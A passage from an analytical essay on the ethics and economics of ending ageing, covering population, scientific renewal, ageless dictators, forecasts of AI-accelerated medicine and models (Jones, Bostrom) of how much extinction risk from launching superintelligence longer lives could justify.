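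Ending ageing would not cause a sudden population crisis in countries like Sweden, and it would help countries whose populations are shrinking. Bulgaria had 6.9 million people in 2021, and the United Nations expects it to have 5.5 million in 2050. According to *Investments in health and mortality reduction*, the 2050 figure would be 5.9 million if Bulgaria's birth rate rose to replacement level immediately, and 6.3 million if its death rates fell to Japan's. In the very long run, though, people who live for a thousand years would need to have very few children or find somewhere else to live.

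### Whether long lives crowd out new ones

Keeping the population at 8.2 billion with an average lifespan of 1,400 years would limit births to about 6 million a year, compared with about 130 million today. Some people would consider longer lives worth that reduction in births, but the philosopher Peter Singer argued in 1991 that they might not be.

Russell Blackford, who replied to Singer in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, describes Singer's scenario in an essay for IEET. A pill slows ageing from middle age, so people live to about 150 instead of 75. In the extra years they are about as healthy as people in their sixties or seventies are today, but slightly less happy than in their first 75 years, partly because life feels less fresh. Because the planet can support only a limited number of people at once, half as many are born.

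Suppose each of a person's first 75 years is worth 10 units of happiness and each of the next 75 is worth 8. Over 150 years, one place on the planet can hold either two people in succession, with 750 units each and 1,500 in total, or one person with 1,350. The pill therefore makes each life much better but reduces total happiness. Singer, who wanted to maximise the total, concluded that we should not develop it.

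Singer's argument depends on the later years being worse. The philosopher Mark Walker disputes this. *Walker on Singer on longevity research* (metamagician3000, 2007) reports his evidence that happiness over a lifetime is U-shaped and lowest in the late thirties or early forties. Ending ageing would also give people better health in their second century than Singer's pill does. If the later years were just as good, the totals would be equal.

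Singer's trade-off also depends on people wanting more children than the planet has room for. That could happen in a world of very long lives, but it isn't the situation in Sweden or Japan. In a country where couples have 1.5 children on average because that is how many they want, a woman who lives to 150 doesn't prevent anyone else from being born.

Blackford accepts Singer's facts for the sake of argument but rejects his goal. He thinks a benevolent person would want whoever comes into existence to have a good life, rather than try to fit as much happiness as possible into the universe. Reason's *Radical Life Extension and the Problem of Malthusian Hells* repeats Blackford's point that maximising the total leads to Parfit's repugnant conclusion, that a huge population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller, very happy one. That is a serious problem for Singer's view,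 but Blackford's own aim of producing "the most fortunate lives" has the opposite problem, since it seems to favour a world of a thousand blissful people over one of a billion who are nearly as happy.

Singer later sounded more favourable to longer lives. In *Do we really want to live to be 1000 years* (The Moscow Times, 2012), he suggested that falling birth rates and new sources of energy might overcome the population objection. He also said that one reason to prefer fewer, longer lives is that only people who have been born can know what they lose by dying.

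In *How much life does a man need?*, Lewis makes a version of the argument without assuming that later years are worse than earlier ones. He thinks a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who has less. On that view, it is better for a new person to live 80 years than for someone who has already lived 80 to live another 80. Since the universe can support only a finite amount of life, he concludes that extending lives is immoral.

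If the value of a life rises with the square root of its length, for example, one life of 1,400 years is worth about 37, while the same years divided into lives of 80 years are worth about 157 in total. But by the same rule, two lives of 40 years are worth more than one of 80 (about 12.6 compared with 8.9). Lewis anticipates this and accepts that the best lifespan is plausibly shorter than the current one. Most people would take that as a reason to doubt the premises. The argument also works only on an impersonal view, because on a person-affecting view nobody loses anything by never being born.

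### Whether new ideas need old people to die

A world with 6 million births a year would have very few newcomers, which might matter even if nobody is wronged by not being born. The saying "science advances one funeral at a time" paraphrases the physicist Max Planck, who said that new scientific truths triumph because their opponents eventually die.

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested the idea on 452 eminent life scientists, mostly American, who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. Their median age at death was 61. For each recent paper from a dead scientist's laboratory, the researchers used software to find other papers on the same narrow topic, whoever had written them. They then compared the resulting 3,076 small fields, each of which had lost a star, with 31,142 similar fields whose stars were still alive.

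One of the scientists studied was Ira Herskowitz, a yeast biologist who died of cancer in 2003. The researchers matched his 1998 paper in *Science* with ten others from the same journal and year that had similar numbers of authors and citations and senior scientists of about his age. They then compared how activity changed after his death in his field and in the fields around those ten papers. This comparison removes changes that affect all of science, such as growth in publishing.

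After a star scientist died, the star's former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the field than they otherwise would have, while everyone else published 8.6% more. The increase in outsiders' papers was largest among the most cited 1%, at about 38%, and the number in the least cited quarter hardly changed. Most of the newcomers had done little or no work in the field before, although many were experienced scientists. They worked on its central problems but drew on newer ideas from elsewhere.

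The stars don't seem to have kept people out deliberately. Only three of the 452 had recently sat on the panels that award federal research grants, and another three had edited journals. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to compete with such prominent scientists. The effect was larger when the star was more eminent, and smaller when the star's friends still controlled money or journals. Azoulay told the American Economic Association that the researchers who are blocked today will later block others.

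This is good evidence that a dominant person can hold back a field without meaning to, but it has some important limits when applied to a world without ageing. The researchers left the stars' own papers out of their counts, so they did not measure what a field lost when its best scientist stopped working. An ageless Herskowitz might have kept making discoveries for centuries. The newcomers also mostly didn't overturn what the field already believed. And Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields such as pure mathematics or particle physics, where people work together very differently.

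The study also can't show whether a field opens up because a star scientist dies or simply because the star is no longer working in it. If a star's presence deters outsiders, a star who moved to another subject after thirty years might open up the field just as well. People with centuries to live would have more time to switch subjects, and might want to after a hundred years on the same one.

In *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris 2018), the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg says he thinks culture and institutions matter more than age in determining whether a society of 300-year-olds would be more conservative in general. He observes that northern Europe, with its old population, doesn't seem especially rigid. When he told his grandmother, who was 107 at the time of the interview, that he was marrying a man, she replied that these were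 modern times. Wiblin mentions British research in which people's political views became more changeable again after they retired. If that is right, some of the stubbornness we associate with age may come from having a position to defend, and ending ageing would let people keep their positions as well as their young minds.

### Rulers who never grow old

Without ageing, a dictator could stay in power for three centuries, which could do far more harm than a professor keeping a post for that long. In *Against immortality?*, Cotton-Barratt (2022) imagines a button that would have stopped people ageing or dying of disease from 100, 300, 1,000 or 3,000 years ago onwards. He would not want to press it, even though it would have averted countless tragedies. Many repressive rulers die of natural causes, and he thinks that without such deaths one of them might well have conquered the world and ruled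 it forever.

That would be a case of value lock-in, in which one set of values or rulers becomes fixed for a very long time. An example would be if the winners of some medieval war had ruled the whole world ever since, with the same opinions about slavery, women and heresy. Much of what we regard as moral progress happened because people with other opinions eventually came to power.

Cotton-Barratt would happily press a button that raised life expectancy by 10% or 50%, but he hesitates to multiply it by a hundred. He thinks an ideal society would probably have ended ageing, but very tentatively guesses that ending it in our present society would make things worse.

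Sandberg is less worried, because he estimates that without ageing the average authoritarian ruler, who now lasts about 12 years, would last about four years longer. He used a database of political leaders and a standard statistical method to estimate how the yearly risk of losing power changes with age and other factors, then removed the effect of age. Sandberg says that few dictators die at home in bed, and that the people around them bring most of them down. He describes the analysis as a little model he had been playing around with, so the numbers are only a rough guide.

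Sandberg's average reign of 16 years corresponds to a risk of losing power of about 6% a year. If every ruler faced that risk every year, only about one in 500 would last a century. But the economist Bryan Caplan thought there was an 80% chance that an immortal Stalin would still have been ruling Russia in 2018, 65 years after his actual death. That implies a yearly risk of only about a third of one per cent. Both figures can be right, because dictators who have already killed their rivals are much safer than new ones.

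In reply to Sandberg, Cotton-Barratt says he is less concerned about the average dictator than about the rare one who could hold power for a thousand years. He suggests, purely as an example, that 2% of dictators might manage it. If the other 98% ruled for an average of 16 years, that 2% would account for more than half of all the years people spent under dictators. The historical record can't rule this out, because every dictator so far has aged and nobody knows which of them would otherwise have lasted a millennium.

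Commenters on the essay pointed out that good people would live longer too. Matt Brooks argued that talented people who cooperate would greatly outnumber the tyrants, who live dangerously and tend to get killed. Cotton-Barratt answered that a tyrant would go after the talented, cooperative people first, as he believes happened in China's Cultural Revolution. Lukas Gloor added that seizing power without scruples is easier than using it well, as destroying is easier than building.

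Death is not a very reliable protection against tyranny. North Korea has had three rulers from one family, and the system survived the deaths of the first two. A party that can choose and train its own successors doesn't need an ageless leader. In Unnatural Selection's *Neurotech*, Sandberg says that a global totalitarian surveillance state might be very stable and hard to escape, which he counts as an existential risk. Ending ageing would make such a state somewhat more likely to last, because it would remove the succession struggles that sometimes bring a regime down. Nobody knows how much more likely, and Sandberg's four years don't settle the question.

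### Who would get the treatment, and who would pay

If only rich people could afford to stop ageing, the world would become unequal in a new way. Men's life expectancy is already about 18 years higher in Australia than in Azerbaijan, according to the figures in *Investments in health and mortality reduction*. If only one of these countries had a cure for ageing, the gap could be more than a thousand years.

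More expects the first effective treatments to be expensive and to reach rich countries first. Fight Aging!'s *A Demographic Model of a World with Negligible Senescence* (2015) quotes a demographic model in which the first challenge is paying for the therapies and distributing them. How long the inequality lasted would depend on the kind of treatment. A pill might become cheap once its patent expired, but repeated surgery, or cells grown separately for each patient, might stay expensive for much longer.

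Unequal access is unfair, but refusing the treatment to everyone would not help the people who can't afford it. Nobody proposes to ban heart transplants because most of the world can't get one. The case is different if people who have the treatment use it to harm those who don't, most likely by accumulating wealth. A fortune that grows by 2% a year after inflation is about seven times as large after a century and about 380 times as large after three. Families can already build up wealth like this, but heirs divide fortunes, waste them, and pay inheritance tax, which would never fall due on the fortune of an owner who didn't die.

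Sandberg points out that children once inherited the farm when they were old enough to run it, whereas people now tend to inherit at about retirement age. Without ageing, most would wait centuries to inherit. Wiblin imagines the old outvoting the young and taxing them at 80% to pay for a permanent retirement. Sandberg doubts this would last, because the young would revolt. The tax would also be unnecessary, since people with healthy bodies can work.

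That is the main reason to think treatment could be widely affordable. More cites Goldman and colleagues (2013), who found that delaying ageing enough to add 2.2 years of mostly healthy life would be worth $7.1 trillion to the United States over fifty years. Delaying ageing would also raise spending on pensions and health care for the old, unless governments raised the eligibility ages.

*The economic value of targeting aging* (Scott, Ellison and Sinclair, 2021) gives much larger figures. It estimates that slowing ageing enough to add one year to American life expectancy would be worth $38 trillion, and ten years $367 trillion. It also finds that each improvement makes the next more valuable, because someone who is healthy at 80 has more to gain from living to 90.

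Scott and colleagues put a price on longer and healthier lives based on how much people will pay to reduce their risk of dying, so these trillions are mostly not money that anyone could spend. The estimate shows that Americans would value slower ageing enormously, but not that the economy would grow by $38 trillion. It also assumes gradual improvements, so it can't be scaled up to a lifespan of 1,400 years. Still, a government that already pays for pensions and dementia care has a strong financial reason to pay for a treatment that lets people of 80 keep working. Poor countries would have the same reason but less money to start with, and might need cheap licences or foreign aid.

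### When it would be right to withhold a cure

Withholding a cure for ageing would mean letting people die whom doctors could save. Cotton-Barratt mentions a period of 200 years when he wonders whether it would be safer to wait. If governments withheld a cure for that long, and if two-thirds of today's 63 million deaths a year are due to ageing, more than 8 billion people would die as a result. This could be justified only if it prevented a terrible harm that no less deadly measure could prevent.

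Crowding doesn't meet that standard, because it would build up over generations and people could respond by having fewer children or having them later. Limits on births can be cruel, and in a very long-lived world they might have to be strict. But a couple who had to wait fifty years for a second child would lose much less than if they died.

Institutions would need to change to limit stagnation and inequality. Sandberg suggests that nobody should be allowed to keep the same job for more than a century, and universities could set a much shorter limit for the head of a laboratory. Funders could reserve grants for people who are new to a field. Governments could tax large fortunes every few decades instead of at death, and buy the treatment for people who can't afford it. Cotton-Barratt likes the idea of term limits but isn't sure that anyone would introduce them. That worry is fair, because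 the people who would have to vote for the limits would lose their jobs.

*Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs* argues that if we took fears about keeping people alive seriously, we would also have to stop research on heart disease and cancer. This is a good reply to worries about pensions and crowding, but not to the worry that a dictator could rule for a thousand years, because curing cancer would add only about 3.5 years to life expectancy.

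Permanent global tyranny is the one harm here that could be bad enough to justify withholding a cure, because later generations might never be able to undo it. Term limits are no help against a ruler who ignores the law. But if a permanent tyranny is as bad as the death of everyone alive when it begins, a delay that costs 8 billion lives would have to turn near-certain tyranny into near-certain freedom to be worth it. Only someone who also counts the generations who would live under the tyranny later could accept that price for a small reduction in the risk. (Whether very long-lived people would themselves care more about those generations is a separate question.)

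A ban on life extension might not work against the dictators it was aimed at. According to Wiblin and Harris, Stalin had his own life-extension programme. A dictator with secret laboratories could keep taking a treatment that was illegal everywhere else while his subjects and foreign opponents grew old and died.

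## Whether advanced AI would end ageing, and how soon

The case for building superintelligence quickly depends on how soon it would cure ageing. If AI would need a century to produce a cure, hardly anyone alive today would benefit from building it sooner. The best-known argument that AI would be much faster comes from Dario Amodei, who worked in biology before he co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models.

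### The compressed century

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works at 10 to 100 times human speed and runs as millions of copies. It has no body, but it can order materials, control laboratory robots and tell technicians which experiments to run. He means an AI that does a biologist's whole job, rather than one that only analyses the biologist's data.

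Amodei estimates that biology produces about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, and that these discoveries drive more than half of its progress. One example is CRISPR, a gene-editing method adapted from the immune system of bacteria. Scientists had known about the bacterial system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it for general gene editing. Amodei thinks cleverer scientists would have seen this sooner. He adds that the same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters, and that many of them are independent, so researchers could pursue them at the same time. He concludes that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times faster and fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10.

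The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks, because it's easy to say afterwards which bacterial oddity deserved attention. But a human biologist has time to study only a few such oddities, and a million copies of an AI could study all of them.

Amodei expects the end of most cancer and a doubling of the human lifespan to 150, among other results. He thinks most people now alive might then reach de Grey's escape velocity and live as long as they want, though he says there is no guarantee that biology allows it.

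In 2024, Amodei counted his 5 to 10 years from the arrival of powerful AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay urging companies to slow down, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the *next* 5 to 10 years. Two months earlier, he had told the health news site STAT that AI was not yet producing ten years of scientific progress a year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster*.

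Other heads of AI companies make similar forecasts. Demis Hassabis, who led Google DeepMind until August 2026 and runs the drug-design company Isomorphic Labs, has suggested that AI could help solve all diseases within a decade. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expects real medical results within 12 to 18 months. He also thinks death could become a choice, but Semana's *Brockman, presidente de OpenAI, sorprendió con declaración inesperada sobre la IA* (2026) notes that he didn't say how or when. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is more careful. EconoTimes' *Sam Altman Hopes AI Will Produce Disease Treatment Candidate Within Years* (2026) reports that he hopes for a candidate treatment for one major disease in the next couple of years, which would still need to go through all its testing.

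Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis and sits on Anthropic's board, expects far less. According to Hindustan Times' *Biology Is Outsmarting Investors Betting Billions on AI Drugs*, he thinks that within a decade AI could cut the average time to develop a drug from 12 years to about 8. He also hopes it can raise the share of drugs entering human trials that win approval from 8% to 12%.

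### Why curing diseases would not be enough

Most of these forecasts are about disease, and the AI companies could be right about that without anyone living to 150. Ashwin and colleagues estimate that even eliminating the diseases of old age would add only 17.4 years to global life expectancy. The case for haste depends on Amodei's bolder forecast about ageing itself.

He bases that forecast mainly on the rise in life expectancy from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century, and says a second doubling would be "on trend". He concedes that slowing ageing is a different task from preventing early deaths, but still trusts the long-run trend.

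The demographic evidence suggests that we shouldn't expect life expectancy to keep rising as it did in the twentieth century. Much of that gain came from saving children, who had most of their lives ahead of them. Once most deaths happen in old age, each further cure adds much less.

*Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* measures the slowdown by birth year. It finds that in the best-performing countries, life expectancy rose by about 0.46 years with each successive birth year from 1900 to 1938. For people born from 1939 to 2000, it forecasts gains 37% to 52% smaller. Even if death rates fell twice as fast as expected, the gain would be only 0.32 years per birth year, because so few early deaths are left to prevent.

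S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2024 from the records of long-lived countries between 1990 and 2019. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now* (2024) summarises their finding that average life expectancy rose over the period but maximum lifespan did not. They think it unlikely that more than 15% of women and 5% of men will ever reach 100. They also consider radical life extension unlikely this century unless medicine can slow ageing itself, a condition that sportärztezeitung's *Lebensverlängerung im 21. Jahrhundert* includes in its German summary.

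Amodei predicts that exception, so the demographers haven't refuted him. They have shown that better treatment of one disease after another won't double the lifespan. Past trends are also a poor guide to new kinds of medicine. According to *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, many experts in the 1960s thought death rates couldn't fall much further, just before treatment for heart disease improved enormously. Amodei's forecast therefore has to be based on what AI could do in the laboratory and the clinic.

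### Where the time goes

The first problem is knowing what a drug should act on. Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company Insitro, compares a drug to a key and the protein it acts on to a lock. Hindustan Times reports that AI is getting better at making keys, but that most drugs that fail in trials do so because they target the wrong protein, even though they fit it well. Nobody can check a theory about Alzheimer's line by line, as mathematicians can check an AI's proof.

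So researchers have to do experiments, which are slow. Cells take days or weeks to grow, and animal studies take months or longer. Amodei says some drugs already lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50%. But rats live for only about three years, and researchers would not live long enough to finish the same experiment in humans.

Drugs then go through three phases of clinical trials. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) gives figures for each phase from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Phase 1 takes several months and tests safety, and about 70% of drugs pass. Phase 2 takes up to two years and looks for signs that the drug works, and a third of drugs pass. Phase 3 takes one to four years and compares the drug with the alternatives in hundreds or thousands of patients, and 25% to 30% pass. Together, these rates imply that only about 6% of drugs that enter trials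 pass all three phases.

Trials of a drug against ageing could take even longer, because people age slowly. Suppose a drug completely stops ageing in 70-year-olds, so that their risk of dying stays at 2% a year instead of rising by a tenth each year. Researchers give the drug to 1,000 people and a placebo to another 1,000. After one year, about 20 people on the drug and 21 on the placebo have died, a difference that could easily be chance. After five years the totals are about 95 and 120, which could still be chance. The result is clear only after ten years, when the totals are about 181 and 284. With 10,000 people in each group, five years would be enough, but one year would still be far too short.

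Now suppose that the treatment makes 70-year-olds biologically 30. Their yearly risk of dying falls to about 0.1%, so one person in the treated group dies in the first year, compared with 21 in the other group. This fits Amodei's best reply to the worry about trials, that they are slow mainly because most drugs barely work. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months. So trials could quickly show that a dramatic rejuvenation works, but could take a decade or more to show that a drug merely slows ageing. Amodei admits in a footnote that scientists might double the human lifespan within his 5 to 10 years and not yet know it.

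A biomarker of ageing would help with the slower drugs. This measurement, perhaps from a blood sample, would show within months whether someone was ageing more slowly. Amodei guesses that it may be the most important missing piece, provided that a drug can't improve the measurement without slowing ageing. But researchers can't fully trust a biomarker until they have seen that people whose scores improve on a drug live longer, which takes at least one long trial.

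Regulation adds further delay, and Amodei thinks much of it is unnecessary. He has since speculated that trials might take one year once AI designs better drugs. Teslo objects in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that a lack of intelligence is rarely the biggest barrier to progress today. A superintelligence could design a better trial, but it would still need patients to volunteer, hospitals to treat them and officials to accept the results.

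Finally, someone has to make and deliver the treatment. Reaching 8.2 billion people in ten years would mean treating more than two million a day. That is feasible for a pill, but much harder for a gene therapy that needs a specialist and months of check-ups.

### Medicine in late 2026

So far, AI has mostly shortened the first part of this process. Insilico Medicine's drug rentosertib treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. *AI is finding drugs faster* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that Insilico took about 18 months to get from finding the target to choosing a drug to develop. The company says its drugs take 12 to 18 months on average to reach that point, compared with 2.5 to 4 years by traditional methods. That saves roughly two of the twelve or so years a drug normally needs.

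Rentosertib is also a partial answer to Koller's point about locks, because Insilico's AI picked out a protein that nobody had linked to fibrosis. In a trial of 71 patients, average lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres over 12 weeks in those on the highest daily dose and fell by 20 millilitres in those on a placebo, according to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*. The next trial will treat 320 patients for a year. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first of them had received the drug, and the doctor leading the trial expects approval to take three or four more years if all goes well.

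The company also reports that rentosertib lowered patients' biological age on six "ageing clocks", which estimate a person's age from measurements of the body. The biomarker problem applies here, because the patients had a serious lung disease, and a drug that made them less ill might well improve their scores without slowing ageing.

Isomorphic Labs is at an earlier stage, with only preclinical results. In November it announced that it had raised $5 billion (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). In January, Hassabis expected its first human trials by the end of the year. NDTV's *Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs Raises $5 Billion In Sequoia-Led Funding Round* reports that he now declines to give a new date and that no AI-designed drug has ever won approval. Whether the second claim is true depends on what counts as AI-designed. Heffernan points to lirafugratinib, a cancer drug that the FDA approved in September,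 whose discoverers used machine learning along with laboratory methods.

None of these drugs was meant to reverse ageing. The closest treatment to that in human trials is partial reprogramming, an attempt to make old cells behave like young ones by briefly switching on genes that are active in early development. If the genes stay on too long, a cell can lose its specialised identity and may turn cancerous. Refractor's *Anti-aging gene therapy makes old cells young again in landmark human trial* explains that the company Life Biosciences therefore uses three of the four standard genes, leaving out the one most closely linked to cancer. The company started with the eye because any harm should stay there.

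In June, *World-first* (Ledford, 2026) reported that the first patient had received the treatment. In October, Life Biosciences (2026) published results for three people with glaucoma, a disease that destroys the nerve cells connecting the eye to the brain. All three had tolerated the treatment for 56 days, and two did better on a test of their field of vision. The results cover only three patients, with no comparison group, so those improvements could easily be due to chance or practice at the test. The trial will follow its participants for up to five years.

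Even if reprogramming succeeded completely in every organ, it might not end ageing, because it changes which genes a cell uses but doesn't repair errors in the DNA itself. Efimov and colleagues estimated that those errors alone would hold the median lifespan to between 146 and 194 years. That would still be a great achievement, and close to Amodei's 150, but far short of 1,400.

### Whether specialised AI could do the same

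Nobody needed superintelligence to develop these treatments. AlphaFold, the system that won Hassabis a share of a Nobel Prize, predicts the shapes of proteins, and nobody fears that it will take over the world. If systems like it could end ageing, people could have most of the medical benefit without the main danger. (They would bring dangers of their own, since someone could use them to design a virus.)

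Amodei's argument suggests that specialised tools like AlphaFold would be too narrow. A protein predictor doesn't decide which theory of ageing to test, invent a new microscope or notice that a bacterial defence could edit human genes. But a model could be much more general than AlphaFold without being superintelligent. *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (Mion, 2026) reports that Claude, a general-purpose model, has found a molecular machine that may work as a new kind of gene editor. Models at roughly that level, working with specialised tools and human biologists, might make many of the discoveries Amodei hopes for.

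How much time superintelligence would save over safer AI depends on what is holding medicine back. It might save decades if medicine lacks good ideas, but it would save much less if progress has to wait for cells to grow and patients to age. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* argues that fitting a century of biological progress into far less time will require much faster experiments and better data, and people can start working on both now. The obstacles that would delay a cure after superintelligence arrives also reduce its advantage over safer AI, which weakens the case for haste.

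### What a lag would cost

Even if superintelligence goes well, rejuvenation might take another 10 or 20 years. The 10-year figure is roughly Narasimhan's eight years to develop a drug plus two to deliver it. The 20-year figure would allow for a failed first attempt.

At today's rate of 63 million deaths a year, 630 million of the 8.2 billion people now alive would die during a ten-year lag, leaving about 7.6 billion to benefit. A twenty-year lag would leave about 6.9 billion. These figures are rough because some of those who died would be children not yet born, while people now alive would become more likely to die as they aged.

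The loss falls mostly on old people. If the risk of dying is 5% a year at 80 and rises by 10% with each year of age, the chances of living to see the treatment are as follows.

| Age when AI succeeds | Alive after 10 years | Alive after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 98% | 94% |
| 60 | 88% | 64% |
| 80 | 43% | 5% |

Better treatments in the meantime would improve these odds, particularly for people in their sixties and seventies. But an 80-year-old who hopes superintelligence will save her has to hope both that it is launched safely and that effective treatments follow soon afterwards.

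Most of the people whose lives superintelligence would extend might have lived long enough for rejuvenation without it. If superintelligence led to rejuvenation in 10 years and specialised AI did so in 30, then on the same rough figures, 630 million people would die before either date and 6.3 billion would live past both. Only the remaining 1.3 billion or so, about 15% of people now alive, would need superintelligence to be rejuvenated. If specialised AI never led to rejuvenation, all 7.6 billion people who live past the first date would need superintelligence.

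## How much risk of extinction a longer life could justify

Suppose a company has built a superintelligence and must launch it today or never. If the launch fails, everyone on Earth dies at once. If it succeeds, people become much richer, live much longer, or both. Launching is a bad bet for the people now alive if the probability of catastrophe is above some threshold, P. A real company could also launch later, which the next section covers, but a choice between now and never is the simplest way to see how much risk a longer life could justify.

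### Why longer life justifies more risk than wealth does

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) first asks what one-off risk of extinction would be worth taking for AI that raises economic growth from 2% a year to 10%. The answer depends mostly on how quickly extra money stops making people better off.

Jones compares money with survival by using what people will pay to reduce their risk of dying. By that measure, a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what the average American consumes in a year. He then makes a common assumption in economics, called bounded utility, that each doubling of consumption closes half the remaining gap to a ceiling on the value of a year of life. If a year at today's average American consumption has a value of 6, a year at twice that consumption has a value of 6.5, ten times gives 6.9, and infinite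 wealth gives 7.

So infinite wealth would make life only a sixth better, while extinction would take away all of it. On these assumptions, Jones finds that 10% growth is worth an extinction risk of up to 4.9%. Even immediate infinite wealth would be worth a risk of only 7.1%, partly because people would keep getting richer without AI.

The results are very different if utility has no ceiling. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption is worth the same, whether from $40,000 to $80,000 or from $40 million to $80 million. In a simpler version of Jones's model, running the AI carries a 1% risk of extinction each year. People with logarithmic utility would run it for 40 years, which would multiply their consumption by 55 and give them a one-in-three chance of killing everyone. People with bounded utility would stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. If the risk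 were 2% a year, neither group would switch the AI on.

Jones made up these yearly risks to illustrate the trade-off. The simpler version also has no growth once the AI is switched off. Houlden (2024), in an extension that shares the title *The AI Dilemma*, adds ordinary growth of 2% a year. He finds that this weakens the case for taking large risks, because people give up less by switching the AI off.

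Jones then supposes that AI also halves the death rate, from 1% a year to 0.5%, so that life expectancy rises from 100 years to 200. The highest extinction risk worth taking then rises from 4.9% to 29%, or from 1.9% to 26.5% if the value of money levels off even faster. In *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), he sums this up as a rise from 4% to "25 percent or even more".

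Jones attributes this to longer life and extinction being "in the same units". Extinction takes away years of life and a lower death rate adds them, so the gain isn't limited in the way the benefit of more money is. Nearly all of the increase in justifiable risk comes from the extra years. On Jones's formula, halving the death rate without any extra growth would justify an extinction risk of about 26%, though he doesn't report that figure.

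In an example without discounting, Jones finds that doubling life expectancy would justify a 50% risk of extinction. The figure is closer to 25% in his main results because he discounts later years at an effective rate of 1% a year. At that rate, a life expectancy of 200 years is worth only a third more than one of 100.

### When launching raises life expectancy

Bostrom leaves wealth aside and asks when launching superintelligence would give people now alive more years of life, weighted by how good those years are. Let m0 be the yearly chance of dying if nobody ever launches it, and m1 the yearly chance after a successful launch. If the yearly risk is constant, life expectancy is one divided by that risk, so people can expect 1/m0 more years without a launch and 1/m1 after a successful one. Let q0 and q1 be the quality of a year of life in each case.

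Without a launch, a person can expect q0/m0 quality-adjusted life-years. With a launch, the person has a chance of 1 − P of getting q1/m1, and a chance of P of getting nothing. Launching is better on average if

(1 − P) × q1/m1 > q0/m0

Dividing both sides by q1/m1 and rearranging gives

P < 1 − (q0 × m1)/(q1 × m0)

The fraction on the right is the value of people's remaining life now divided by its value after a success. Bostrom puts remaining life expectancy now at 40 years, because global life expectancy is about 73 and the median person is a little over 30. So m0 is 1/40, or 2.5% a year. If people had 1,400 years left after a success, at the same quality of life, launching would raise life expectancy if P were below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If success added only 20 years, P would have to be below 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

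Better lives raise these figures further:

| Life expectancy after success | Quality unchanged | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

Quality of life hardly matters in the first row, because 1,400 years are already worth 35 times as much as 40, but it matters a great deal in the second. If AI cured poverty and depression but did little about ageing, most of the case for taking a large risk would depend on how much better life became.

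An earlier model gives a similar result. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised to find that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and added that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

### What the 97% depends on

Bostrom gets 97% by assuming that success gives everyone 1,400 years, that nobody would otherwise cure ageing, that every year counts equally, and that failure is no worse than sudden death. The table shows how the result changes under different assumptions. Only the 97% is Bostrom's own figure. The others follow from his condition or from simple extensions of it.

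| Assumption | Risk at which launching breaks even |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years after success, 40 without a launch | 97% |
| Success gives a 30-year-old 120 more years | 67% |
| Another cure for ageing would arrive in 30 years | 15% |
| Each later year counts for less, at 3% a year | 44% |
| Extra years add less and less value | 93% |
| A 3% discount rate and diminishing value | 35% |
| Failure is as bad as 1,400 years of life are good | 49% |
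| Failure is that bad, with a 3% discount rate | 22% |

In reply to readers, Bostrom said he had picked 1,400 "somewhat arbitrarily", to show that life expectancy can rise even at high levels of risk. A larger number would barely raise the break-even risk, which is already close to 100%. But if AI extended lives only to 150, as Amodei predicts, a 30-year-old would gain 80 years and the break-even risk would fall to 67%.

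The acceptable risk depends most on whether ageing could be cured another way. In the case from the end of the previous section, superintelligence leads to rejuvenation in 10 years and specialised AI does so in 30. Most people now alive would live to see either cure, so they would lose only a modest share of their expected years if superintelligence were not launched. Launching it would break even at an extinction risk of about 15%, or about 8% with a 3% discount rate. Nobody knows whether specialised AI would end ageing in 30 years, but someone who thinks it probably would should accept far less risk than 97%.

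#### Caring less about later years

At a discount rate of 3%, a year of life 23 years from now counts for half as much as one lived today, and a year a century from now for about a twentieth. Forty more years of life expectancy are then worth about 18 years at full weight, and 1,400 are worth about 33. Living forever would be worth hardly more. Bostrom's own results at this rate are consistent with a break-even risk of 44%. He finds that, with no prospect of making AI safer, launching is best at a risk of 20% and never launching is best at 50%.

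It isn't obvious that people should discount their own lives like this. The formula already accounts for the chance of dying before a later year, so the 3% reflects only caring less about later years because they are further off. A woman who discounts her later years at age 20 may well regret it at 90.

McMahan's account offers a better reason to give distant years less weight, because people are less closely connected to their distant future selves. If that connection halves every 30 years, ending ageing raises a 20-year-old's stake in the future from about 33 weighted years to 42, which would justify an extinction risk of about 21%. It raises an 85-year-old's stake from 5.6 weighted years to 42, which would justify a risk of about 87%.

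#### Diminishing value of extra years

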